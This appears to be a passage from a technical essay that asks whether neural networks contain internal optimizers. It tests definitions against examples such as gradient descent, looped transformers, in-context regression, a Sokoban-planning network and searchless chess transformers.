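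Layers take separate steps instead of moving continuously, but a similar result holds for steps. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, show that if a quantity never rises from one step to the next, one can write each step as a matrix times a version of that quantity's gradient, as long as this gradient isn't zero. Whether the quantity falls depends on the matrix. In their continuous-time version, even a frictionless pendulum has equations of this form, with its energy as the quantity, although it never loses energy or comes to rest. Its matrix turns the gradient sideways, so the pendulum moves along lines of constant energy. The presence of a gradient in an update is therefore weak evidence that the update minimizes anything.

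*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* measured the cosine between a block's correction and the slope of the loss in image classifiers. The cosine was negative but far from −1, its value for a gradient descent step. For any single image where the correction points even slightly downhill, one could choose a geometry in which the cosine is exactly −1. But no geometry can turn an uphill correction into a downhill one, because the product of the slope and the correction, which approximates the change in the loss, doesn't depend on how one measures lengths and angles. The negative sign is therefore evidence about the network, while whether the block performs "gradient descent" depends on the geometry, so that claim has content only if someone chooses the geometry before looking at the corrections.

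### Choosing the target and the measure beforehand

The natural reply to the whole argument is that one must name the target and the measure before looking at the run, because a person who could switch targets after seeing the result would never be wrong. Another comment under Flint's essay illustrates this. Flint says a satellite isn't an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after someone pushes it off course. The comment points out that friction with the thin upper atmosphere gradually brings satellites down. If the target is "a scorched pile of junk on the surface of the Earth", a satellite without an engine approaches it from almost any orbit and despite most nudges. This claim has content, since a hard enough push would send the satellite away for good, but it concerns a different target from Flint's.

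This reply works reasonably well for networks. A data set fixes the correct answers, and the loss function gives a measure that doesn't depend on what the layers do. A network with random weights gets no closer to the correct answers on average. The measure can also reveal a failure, as when the image classifiers' test loss rose after the final block.

A second reply is that the quantity should fall in every run the process could have made, not only in the run that someone observed. This is what distinguishes the ball in a valley from a billiard ball. But column addition shows that neither reply gets as far as one might hope. Three measures seem natural for it:

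- *The number of columns left.* It falls from 3 to 0 in every possible run, including runs in which someone alters a digit and the result is wrong.
- *The numerical difference from the correct sum.* From a register that starts at 000 it never rises, but from one that starts at 740 it does. The register then reads 744, 734 and 734, so the difference goes from 6 to 10 before it drops to 0.
- *The number of wrong digits.* Every step writes a correct digit, so this number never rises and always ends at zero, whatever the two numbers are and whatever the register contained at first.

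The first measure meets the condition in the second reply without leading to any particular answer, so a measure that falls in every run isn't enough to show convergence. The second shows that the choice between two sensible measures can decide whether a process counts as converging. The third is awkward because, by these standards, it makes column addition a process that converges on its answer. It names the correct sum as the target, anyone could have proposed it in advance, and it holds for all starting contents and all questions.

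Banach's theorem does rule out one version of this claim. The machine's complete state includes the column it is working on, and once it has finished, it leaves the register alone. If someone changes the finished register to 739, it stays at 739, so every possible register content belongs to a finished state that is a fixed point. A contraction can have only one fixed point, because it brings any two states closer together, while two fixed points stay the same distance apart. Column addition is therefore not a contraction on its complete states under any distance. If one instead treats the entire addition as a single step that acts on the register alone, the step sends every content to 734 and is a contraction under any distance. The second reader's defense of the one-shot solver depends on the same change of description. Anyone who claims convergence therefore has to define the states and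 steps in advance, as well as name the target and the measure.

The solver is more of an optimizer than a random program partly because its result minimizes an objective that can be stated without mentioning the program. But this is also true of the adding machine, because 734 minimizes (x − 478 − 256)². For any function g and any input a, the value g(a) minimizes (x − g(a))². An objective fixed in advance therefore distinguishes programs that do what they are supposed to do from programs that don't, but it doesn't determine which of the working programs are optimizers.

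I think the remaining difference is whether the objective can be used to grade guesses without giving away the answer. Grading a guess with (x − 478 − 256)² requires doing the subtraction, which practically gives the sum. But (x² − 2)² gives 0.0016 for the guess 1.4 and 0.0625 for the guess 1.5, so anyone can see that 1.4 is better without knowing √2. This makes it possible to search for √2 by improving a guess, which the formula for addition doesn't really allow. The difference is a matter of degree, and it concerns the problem rather than the process, since a program could look up √2 in a table without grading any guesses.

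### The rock that runs every program

An older dispute about whether physical objects compute has the same structure. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next). If an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, one can label whatever physical state the rock is in during the first minute as A, during the second as B and during the third as A again. This works because the rock keeps changing slightly and is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Putnam's labels, like the distances in premise 2, come from someone who already knows the run.

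David Chalmers replied in the 1996 paper *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a rock implements an automaton only if it would also have followed the automaton's rule had it been in some other state. This is the same requirement as in the second reply above, and Chalmers showed that it isn't enough for automata without inputs. An object that contains a reliable clock and a dial meets this requirement, because the dial can stand for different starting states and the clock ensures that the object never repeats a state. One can then label every combination of dial setting and clock time so that the labels follow the rule. The count of columns or layers left is such a clock, since it advances correctly whatever happens to the rest of the state.

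Chalmers also requires that the automaton's state have several parts, that each correspond to a separate part of the object, and that the rule hold for all combinations of their values. To apply this to refinement, we would have to specify which part of a network's state holds the question and which holds the provisional answer, then predict what the next layers do for combinations that never occur in a normal run. This is easy for the square-root program. It is harder for a residual stream, where the question and the provisional answer are directions in the same vector, and we have to find them before we can change one and leave the other alone.

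## First test: whether the network contains an objective

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search guided by an "explicitly represented" objective. Before looking for an objective inside a network, one has to decide what would count as finding one. At least three different claims could be meant:

- *The descent claim.* Some function of the state falls as the network runs.
- *The slope claim.* The network computes each update from the slope of a function.
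- *The scoring claim.* The network represents a score for candidate answers and uses it to choose between them.

The descent claim is too weak to serve as a test, because for almost any process that settles, mathematicians can find a function afterward that decreases as the process runs. The scoring claim excludes some of the most familiar optimizers, although it is closest to the wording of the definition.

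### A search that needs its objective and one that doesn't

Suppose a program looks for √2 by trying numbers. It computes the objective, (x² − 2)², for 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 and keeps 1.4, which gives the lowest value. Then it compares 1.39, 1.4 and 1.41 and keeps 1.41. Without the objective, this program couldn't choose between the numbers. Flint's program could still take its steps without its objective, because they use only the slope.

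This isn't a quirk of Flint's code. The textbook rule for gradient descent on a function f is

w ← w − η · (slope of f at w)

where η is the step size. Lecture notes on optimization from UBC prove that each step lowers f, unless the slope is already zero, as long as η is less than 2/β. Here β is a limit on how much the slope can change per unit of distance. Between 1 and √2, the slope of Flint's objective changes by at most 16 per unit, so any η below 0.125 would work there, and Flint uses 0.001. The value of f matters for the proof, but the rule never uses it.

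Read strictly, the scoring claim rules out gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues count as an optimizer. The slope claim seems like a fairer reading of "explicitly represented". If the slope is known everywhere, adding it up along a path recovers the function, apart from a constant, so a program with a formula for the slope contains practically the whole objective. But this reading is only useful if the slope claim can be false.

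### When an update is the slope of something

If the state is a single number, the change made by any continuous rule equals the downhill slope of some function. The rule s ← s/2 + 3 adds 3 − s/2 to the state, which is the downhill slope of (s − 6)²/4. The doubling rule s ← 2s adds s, which is the downhill slope of −s²/2. That function has no lowest value, so a process can follow a slope forever without settling.

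The claim can fail when the state has two or more numbers. Let the state be (x, y), and let each round add a correction with two entries. In ordinary geometry, the correction is the downhill slope of some function only if changing y affects the first entry exactly as much as changing x affects the second. For longer states, the same must hold for every pair of entries, which means the correction's matrix of derivatives, or *Jacobian*, must be symmetric.

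Consider this rule:

new x = 0.5x − 0.5y
new y = 0.5x + 0.5y

Suppose each round adds the correction (−0.5x − 0.5y, 0.5x − 0.5y) to the state (x, y). The state then moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (0, 0.5). Its squared length goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and it halves in every round from any other start too. The descent claim is therefore true for squared length, a simple function that anyone could have named in advance. However, no function has these corrections as its gradient. For a gradient, raising y by 1 would have to change the first entry by the same amount as raising x by 1 changes the second, but here the first entry falls by 0.5 and the second rises by 0.5.

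To see why, suppose such a function existed and think of it as the height of a landscape. Someone walks around a square from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0). The slopes add up to a climb of 0.25 along the first side and descents of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25 along the other three. The walker is back at the starting point but one unit lower, which is impossible.

The rule is a stepwise version of the spiral from the previous section. One can describe that spiral as steepest descent everywhere except at its center by redefining lengths and angles from point to point. A single geometry for the whole plane wouldn't be enough, because a linear rule that follows a slope in a fixed geometry can't keep circling its rest point, and this rule turns the state by 45 degrees in every round.

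The slope claim could therefore be false. For a residual stream with 4,096 entries, it requires more than eight million pairs of derivatives to match, and ordinary training does not obviously make them match.

### Energies for transformers

Several groups have looked for a function, usually called an *energy*, that a transformer's layers descend. Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022) asked in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* whether any energy has descent steps that match the forward pass. They found major obstacles and claim to have overcome them "at least partially".

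Most of the difficulty comes from *attention*, the part of a layer that lets a token take in information from other tokens. It compares the token's vector with theirs and adds up their contributions, giving closer matches more weight. *YuriiFormer* (2026) assigns one energy to attention and another to the part of the layer that processes each token separately. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) does the same, and builds the attention energy from the products between token vectors. But a trained layer multiplies the vectors by learned matrices before it compares and adds them, and the energy in *Momentum Streams* leaves those matrices out.

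The conditions are demanding once the matrices are included. According to *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025), the usual energy for attention requires symmetric weight matrices, a single attention head (real layers run several in parallel) and continuous time instead of separate steps. The paper only partly relaxes the first two. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) also assumes symmetry. It notes that learned weights may not be symmetric, though their symmetric part is expected to determine where the tokens end up in the long run.

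In most language models, symmetry fails for a simpler reason. A token's update can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Changing the second token's vector can change the fifth token's update, but changing the fifth's vector can't change the second's update. *Backpropagation as Physical Relaxation* (2026) makes the same argument about layers. Each layer feeds the next but not the previous one, so the feed-forward computation cannot be the slope of any single function of all the layers' activations.

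These arguments rule out an energy for all tokens or all layers together, but not one for a single token while the others stay fixed. They also allow a different function for each layer, though it would be odd to call that pursuing an objective. *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) suggests that looped networks, which reuse the same weights in every round, fit the idea of one energy better than stacks of different layers do, which makes them the natural place to look for one.

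### A looped model written as an optimizer

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers as Optimizers*, derive the update of a looped language model from gradient descent. Let y be the state and B the blocks that the loop repeats, so that the plain loop is y ← B(y). Their starting point is gradient descent with *weight decay*, an extra pull toward zero of strength λ:

y ← y − η · (slope + λy)

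They treat the blocks' output as a target, t = B(y), and use the objective −y · t, which is lower the further y extends in the direction of t. If t stays fixed while y varies, the slope of this objective is −t. Setting the step size η and the decay λ both to 1 gives

y − (−t + y) = t = B(y)

So the plain loop is a gradient step. Input injection changes little, because we can replace y with y plus the injected input in the objective.

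The algebra is correct, but it doesn't use any property of B, so it works for every map. For example, the two-number rule above takes (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). With t = (0.5, 0.5), the slope is (−0.5, −0.5) and the decay term is (1, 0). Subtracting both from (1, 0) gives the rule's output, (0.5, 0.5), even though no function has this rule's updates as its gradient.

There is no contradiction, because the objective changes in every round along with t. Together with the decay term, the objective amounts to half the squared distance between y and t, so a step of size 1 lands exactly on t. The doubling rule shows that the state can grow without limit even when every round exactly minimizes its own objective. Starting from 1, its targets are 2, 4, 8 and so on.

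The derivation requires holding t fixed, but in a real loop t depends on y. For the two-number rule, y · B(y) is half the squared length of y, so the true slope of −y · B(y) is −y, and the decay term cancels it. True gradient steps on this objective would therefore never move the state from (1, 0).

Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that holding the target fixed is "only a convention" for deriving the update, and that the local objective differs from the loss used in training. They offer the framework mainly as a way to design better loops, so it is fair to judge it by the loops it led to.

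### What better scores show about a trained network

If a loop's blocks read its state through a matrix H, a gradient step must write their output back through the transpose of H, because the gradient with respect to the state contains that transpose. Two existing designs, Parcae and HyperLoop, don't do this. HyperLoop keeps four parallel copies of the state and uses one set of weights to combine them for the blocks and another to distribute the blocks' output. When Huang and colleagues made it use the same weights for both, its average accuracy on six commonsense benchmarks rose from 58.93 to 59.47 percent. The corresponding change to Parcae raised its average from 59.14 to 59.29 percent.

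They also built a new loop, OperLoop, around a *delta objective*, half the squared distance between the blocks' input and output, so each update depends on the difference between the two. Removing the delta objective lowered the average of six math, code and reasoning scores from 25.58 to 24.84. OperLoop's step size can only shrink from one round to the next, as step sizes usually do during training. Letting the step size vary freely lowered the same average to 24.02, though commonsense accuracy was very slightly higher.

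These gains are small, and all compared runs used the same random seed, so it is hard to know how much of the gains is due to chance. The aligned HyperLoop's 0.54-point gain includes a rise of 3.16 points on the easier version of a science test and a fall of 3.25 points on the harder one. But training loss and perplexity also improved for both aligned models, so the effect may well be real.

Even a large and reliable gain would mainly show that optimization is a good source of ideas for designing loops. Using one set of weights for reading and writing also leaves fewer parameters to learn, and shrinking steps may help simply by keeping the state from swinging back and forth, as Huang and colleagues suggest. Simulated annealing, a search method modeled on the slow cooling of metal, also works well, although it involves no physical cooling.

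Researchers would have to measure a trained loop to learn whether it follows a slope. The delta objective is zero only at a fixed point, so they could record it in every round and see whether it falls. A fall would support only the descent claim. To test the slope claim, they could estimate the Jacobian of the loop's update at states the network visits and check how close it is to symmetric.

### Regression inside a forward pass

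The evidence is much better for small transformers that learn from examples in their input. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) tested a network that received input-output pairs from a hidden linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input. The network used linear attention, which omits softmax, the step that normally turns the match scores into weights adding up to 1. The paper showed that one such layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error of the examples.

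Suppose the hidden rule is "multiply by 3", the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the new input is 4. Gradient descent looks for a multiplier w. It starts at w = 0, where the slope of the loss (half the average squared error) is −7.5, and with a step size of 0.2 it moves to w = 1.5, which predicts 6 for the new input. The attention layer gets there without storing w. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, uses the products as weights for the example outputs, and scales the sum by the step size divided by the number of examples:

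0.1 × (4 × 3 + 8 × 6) = 6

At the same time, the layer replaces the example outputs, 3 and 6, with the remaining errors, 1.5 and 3. A second layer can then repeat the calculation with these errors, adding 0.1 × (4 × 1.5 + 8 × 3) = 3 to the prediction and raising it to 9. A third layer raises it to 10.5, and the predictions approach the correct answer, 12.

No layer computes the loss itself, so this network would fail the scoring claim for the same reason as Flint's program. But it satisfies the slope claim with a loss that one can write down from the examples alone.

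It also shows that the symmetry condition depends on what one counts as the state. If the remaining errors are r₁ and r₂, each layer changes them by

change in r₁ = −0.1 × (r₁ + 2r₂)
change in r₂ = −0.1 × (2r₁ + 4r₂)

Here r₂ affects r₁ exactly as much as r₁ affects r₂. Adding the prediction to the state breaks this symmetry, because the prediction depends on the errors but never affects them. A language model whose tokens cannot read later tokens could therefore fail the condition when all its tokens are considered together and still run gradient descent on something they encode. Applying the condition fairly requires specifying in advance which quantity is supposed to follow the gradient.

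A layer that can do gradient descent won't necessarily learn to do it. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single layer on random problems with ten inputs and compared it with the layer they had constructed by hand. The two layers had the same loss. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights didn't change the loss. When the inputs were larger than in training, both layers got worse in the same way.

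Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. A loop of two rounds matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps. Five layers with separate weights matched it too, but only after the researchers fitted a different step size and transformation strength for each layer. In the five-layer case, averaging the trained and constructed weights did raise the loss. The authors stress that their findings concern small transformers and simple regression problems.

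Later work complicates the picture, even for regression. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts a proof by Ahn and colleagues that a simplified linear transformer with the best possible weights performs one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent, which multiplies the slope by a matrix before taking the step. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports convergence at a rate typical of methods that use curvature as well as slope. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) mentions a 2024 study of adversarial attacks, which are changes to the input designed to cause errors. Attacks on transformers transferred poorly to classical algorithms, and even to transformers trained from a different random seed. One would expect the same attacks to work on all of them if they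 ran the same procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent treatment of deep learning theory, still poses the question of which algorithm a trained transformer emulates. The squared error may be the right objective for all these networks even if they lower it in different ways.

For ordinary language models, the case is much weaker. Dai and colleagues had reported that examples in a prompt change a model's internal vectors in much the same way as fine-tuning, which trains the weights on those examples. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with untrained models, which can't learn from a prompt. On one set of movie reviews, the cosine between the two changes was 0.05 for the trained model and 0.09 for the untrained one. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention, the trained model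 scored higher than the untrained one on three of five data sets. They also found that the earlier study's version of the cosine can give a similarity of 0.25 for completely random changes.

The order in which layers are computed is another reason to doubt that a prompt acts like fine-tuning. The gradient for one layer's weights depends on all the layers after it, but in a forward pass each layer can use only information from earlier layers. When Deutch and colleagues changed gradient descent so that each layer used only information available at that depth, the average cosine rose from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, found that the order of the examples affects in-context learning and gradient descent differently in LLaMA-7B, and they call the equivalence "an open hypothesis". These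 objections don't apply to the regression networks, because gradient descent there adjusts a small implicit model and not the transformer's own weights.

### One step is sometimes better than the minimum

A network can follow the slope of a function even when minimizing that function would make its answers worse. In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) trained a single attention layer to remove noise. The layer receives several clean samples and one noisy sample, and has to estimate the noisy sample as it was before the noise was added. They show that the trained layer starts from the noisy sample and takes one gradient step on an energy function that depends on the clean samples.

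Suppose each clean sample is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. If the noisy sample is 0.5, the original was 1 with a probability of about 88 percent, so the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is about 0.76. A suitable attention layer computes this estimate exactly in one step. Applying the layer repeatedly to its own output would move the estimate to 0.91, then 0.95, and finally to about 0.96, which minimizes the energy but is a worse estimate than 0.76.

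The layer therefore satisfies the slope claim, but it isn't good at minimizing the energy. Someone who found the energy and assumed that the network's purpose was to minimize it would be wrong. Training shaped the weights to reduce the task's own objective, the expected squared error, and the layer does this by stopping before the energy reaches its minimum.

### A network that chooses between paths

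A neural network needs only simple operations to choose the option with the higher score. The larger of two numbers a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a), where ReLU, a common component of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets*, a short forum post, uses this to argue that current networks could select among options internally. Some of the best evidence that training can produce such a mechanism comes from a network that plays Sokoban.

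In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a simulator for trying out moves. It has three layers, which run three times before every move, and its state persists from one move to the next. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already found plans in a network of the same design by training small classifiers to read them. Taufeeque and colleagues read the plans directly.

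The state contains 96 grids of numbers, called channels, with one entry per square of the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square mostly means that a box or the player will later move from that square in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent. Editing the path channels for boxes made the network choose a different move, as intended, 86.3 percent of the time.

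The network builds its plans using weights that extend a path by one square in the direction of its channel, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. These weights encode where a move leads, so the researchers describe them as part of a *transition model*, which represents how actions change the board. Walls produce negative numbers, which the same weights pass back along the path until a dead end disappears. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four more networks trained from different random seeds.

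To see how the network chooses between routes, the researchers built a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes were active at first. The channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the slightly stronger route soon eliminated the other. When they set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

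This comes close to the scoring claim. The network holds two candidates, each with a strength, and the strengths determine which one it chooses. Deleting the comparison removes the choice, as it would in the program that tries out numbers. The network only compares directions on one square, and it doesn't compute a single score for a complete route. But the positive and negative numbers passed along a path bring that square information about the rest of the route.

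It is less clear what the strengths measure. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to, though in their slides they more cautiously call them "sort of a value function". The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a real value function would give longer routes lower values, but the strengths are not lower for longer routes. The network still tends to take the shorter route, because paths grow only a few squares per round and the shorter one usually connects first. It can therefore favor the shorter route without measuring the length of either. The researchers used this dependence on which path connects first to make the network take the longer of two routes.

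The paper concludes that this network is a mesa-optimizer. That is reasonable if a local competition between paths counts as search, and the definition doesn't require the network's objective to match its training reward. But the objective would have to be something like connecting boxes to targets without running into walls. The preference for short routes affects almost every plan the network makes, but it comes from the timing of the computation and isn't part of the score.

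## Second test: whether the process works across inputs, starting points and goals

Finding an objective inside a network requires taking the network apart. It would be easier to give the network unfamiliar cases and see whether it still works, since one would expect a process that optimizes to cope with them better than one that has merely stored its answers. But a process can be general in three senses:

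- *Over questions.* It gives correct answers for many inputs, such as the square roots of 2, 3 and 10,000.
- *Over starting guesses.* It reaches the same answer to the same question from many provisional answers.
- *Over goals.* A small change makes it pursue something else, such as cube roots instead of square roots. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint calls this retargetability.

Changing the 2 in Flint's program to a 3 is a borderline case between a new goal and a new question. The 2 is part of his code, so the change gives the program a new goal, but if the program took the number as its input, the same change would only be a new question. We can separate them by defining the goal as the rule that determines the right answer to every question. Under this definition, √3 is a new question, while computing cube roots would be a new goal.

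### Four ways to find a square root

The simplest method of finding square roots is a table. Suppose it lists √1 = 1, √2.25 = 1.5 and √4 = 2. It gives the correct root for 1, 2.25 and 4, and no answer for any other number.

Someone who wants more can fit a curve to the table. Exactly one quadratic passes through all three entries:

√a ≈ (54 + 55a − 4a²) / 105

For 3, which isn't in the table, the formula gives 1.743, and the true square root is 1.732. Between 1 and 4, the error stays below 1 percent. But for 100, the formula gives about −328 instead of 10.

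*Newton's rule* is the averaging method that served earlier as an example of refinement:

x ← (x + a/x) / 2

For a = 10,000 and a guess of 1, the first round makes the guess much worse by raising it to 5,000.5. The guess then roughly halves in each round until it gets close to the root, and after ten rounds it is 100.0000003. Any other positive guess also leads to 100. A negative guess leads to −100, and a guess of 0 fails because the rule divides by the guess. Replacing a/x with a/x² makes the rule settle on the cube root instead, though more slowly. Newton's rule is therefore general across inputs, starting points and goals.

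Schools used to teach a method for finding a square root one digit at a time. For √2, the first digit is 1, the largest digit whose square is at most 2, and the remainder is 1. To get the next digit, one appends two zeros to the remainder, which makes it 100, and doubles the root found so far, which gives 2. The next digit is the largest d for which (20 + d) × d is at most 100, which is 4, because 24 × 4 = 96 and 25 × 5 = 125. This leaves a remainder of 4. Repeating the step gives 1 and then 4, so the first four digits are 1.414.

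This method works for every positive number, to any number of digits. It handles a wider range of numbers than Flint's program, which optimizes by Flint's definition but fails if one replaces the 2 with 10,000. Starting from 1, the estimate goes to 41, then to 1,405, then to about minus 11 million. With Flint's step size, the program can't converge on the square root of any number above 250.

But the digit method has no starting guess and never revises a digit. Its partial results approach √2 only in the sense that column addition approaches the sum. Finding the largest digit that fits is a small search, but long division contains the same search, and if it counted as optimization, so would much of school arithmetic.

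### Why the starting guess matters most

Generality over questions is therefore not enough for optimization. It isn't necessary either, since Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system even though it has only one place to go. The ball isn't retargetable, so generality over goals isn't necessary under his definition. Retargetability also can't show that a system optimizes, because Flint defines it only for systems that already do. But if a tiny change redirects a system, its goal is presumably stored in one place, separate from the machinery that pursues it.

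Unlike the digit method, Newton's rule works from different starting guesses, and this is the kind of generality that matters. But the process has to use the guess, which the adding machine doesn't do, because it writes its digits into the register whatever was there before. The result also has to depend on the question. This rules out s ← s/2, which approaches 0 whatever the question is.

Some trivial processes meet even these conditions. Repeatedly applying the rule s ← s/2 + e converges to the same value from every start and to a different value for every e, but it only doubles e. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "attractors as boring optimization". Most definitions count any process that starts in a basin of attraction, although most people are interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive. Showing that a process works from many starting guesses can establish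 that it refines an answer, but not that the refinement is hard to achieve.

### In an ordinary network, the starting state is the question

Newton's rule stores the input a and the guess x separately, so we can change x without changing a. In an ordinary network, the starting state is the encoded input, and each input has exactly one. Changing the state given to the first layer therefore changes the problem too. If every starting state led to the same final state, the network would give the same output for every input.

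Input injection removes this difficulty, so a looped network can start from random noise, as Logan's did, and still answer the question. A transformer can also keep the input separate from the current estimate without injection, by storing them in the vectors of different tokens. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a small linear transformer that receives examples of a linear rule and estimates its coefficients. The examples stay in the context unchanged, and each round uses them and the previous estimate to compute a new one.

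Changing the input to an ordinary language model also changes the question it is given, so success on tests that vary the input shows only the kind of generality that the digit method also has.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Researchers often run such tests to find out whether a network has learned answers or works them out. Beren Millidge describes the difference in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. *Direct optimization* searches for the best answer to each problem when it arrives. A chess program that explores possible continuations before each move does this, and with more time it can explore further. *Amortized optimization* is done in advance, by fitting a function to many problems with known solutions. The function then maps a new problem straight to an answer. Collecting the solutions takes a lot of work, but the method is called amortized because that work is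 spread over all later uses.

For a problem x, the two look like this:

direct: answer = the y with the lowest loss L(x, y)

amortized: answer = f_w(x), with the weights w fixed beforehand

The quadratic is a small amortized solver, and Newton's rule is close to a direct solver because it works out each answer when it receives the number. The digit method is neither, because nobody fitted it to solved examples and it doesn't compare or improve complete answers. Training might well produce a network that works like the digit method, and that network would handle unfamiliar inputs without optimizing.

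Millidge expects direct and amortized optimization to differ most on problems unlike those in training. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution, while an amortized one would only give the best estimate of the solution its training data suggests. How well an amortized optimizer does on new problems depends on how well its fitted function generalizes. Millidge thinks current networks almost certainly can't generalize accurately to problems arbitrarily far from their training data.

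Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo used a network to suggest promising moves to a search, and *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) describes a middle case in which a learned mapping refines its own answer step by step. Millidge also thinks a direct optimizer could form inside a forward pass, and that in-context regression may be an early example. But he expects powerful ones to be difficult to form because the number of layers is fixed and there is no recurrence. One reader replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that the space of feed-forward networks is large enough to contain surprises.

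*Clarifying mesa-optimization* reaches a similar view with the example of a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to search and relies on heuristics shaped by years of play, including many slow searches. The post argues that networks contain similar heuristics, with bits of search mixed in. A network with n layers can take only n steps, and n steps of a textbook search would probably do worse than good heuristics. A feed-forward network also can't reuse a layer, so it would have to store a copy of the search procedure in each layer that runs it.

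The post predicts that a network trained on small versions of the knapsack problem won't rediscover *dynamic programming*, the method programmers often use to solve it. The problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit, and dynamic programming builds up the answer from solutions for smaller limits. The post also predicts that networks trained on mazes or chess won't apply one search step over and over. A reader expected a network to rediscover dynamic programming for knapsack if it has more layers than the largest weight. One of the post's writers answered that finding dynamic programming in a network would change their view "quite a bit". The network that plans in Sokoban isn't a clear counterexample, because it is recurrent, and the post says its arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence.

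### Chess with the pieces rearranged

Chess is a natural test because it can be played well with or without search. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with about 270 million parameters to choose moves without searching. This was pure amortization, since for each of some 525 million positions the transformer learned to predict the move that Stockfish, a strong engine that does search, had rated highest.

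Before training a chess network, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same color. The network then agreed with Stockfish's first choice on 56.3 percent of ordinary test positions and on about 30 percent of the two kinds it had never seen. The drop was much smaller on puzzles, from 70.5 to 67.7 percent. The puzzles are probably the fairer comparison because each has only one good move, while in other positions the network can choose a good move and still be marked wrong.

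In more extreme positions, the network usually followed the rules of chess but played poorly. On boards with up to fifteen white knights, 90.2 percent of its moves were legal, but only 2 percent matched Stockfish's first choice.

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish. The games included Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, and Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. For Horde, they replaced the usual Stockfish with a variant that supports the game's rules. The network also played against people and programs on the website Lichess.

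| Game | Network's rank among the six players | Rating on Lichess |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 6th | 1178 |

The tournament fits Millidge's prediction, since rearranging the pieces hurt the network more than it hurt opponents that search. On Lichess, though, the network's rating was as high in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that this is because human players also rely on patterns and memorized openings. If so, people would also play worse in Chess960, which would hide the network's loss. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a larger drop for another searchless model of the same size, from a rating of 2750 in standard chess to near amateur level in Chess960.

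### Which kind of method fails first

Other amortized solvers also get worse gradually as problems differ more from the training data. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) trained an agent to find hidden goals on a semicircle with a radius of 0.7. When only the radius changed, the agent's score fell from 0.99 at 0.7 to 0.98 at 0.75 and 0.41 at 1.0. A score of about 1 is near-optimal.

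High performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance on unfamiliar problems. *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026) compared three neural solvers for combinatorial problems. AM and SymNCO were excellent on familiar problems, but their performance collapsed when the problem distribution shifted. POMO was mediocre throughout but robust to the shift.

But some methods with an amortized part work well on unfamiliar inputs. *Bayesian optimization on amortized search space* (2026) combines a trained network that selects drug doses with a further search. The combined method remained robust for patients whose characteristics differed from the training population by up to three standard deviations. The search may partly explain this robustness.

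*Model of Models* (2026) tested two ways to learn a sine wave from a few points. One is a trained network that reads the points and outputs a specialized model in a single pass. The other, MAML, takes gradient steps on the points, starting from weights trained to make this adaptation fast. When the waves became taller than any in training, the network's errors grew about tenfold from one range of heights to the next. MAML did even worse. Its fixed step size was too large for the taller waves, so its updates exploded, as they do when Flint's program has to find the root of 10,000. A second kind of shift favored MAML.

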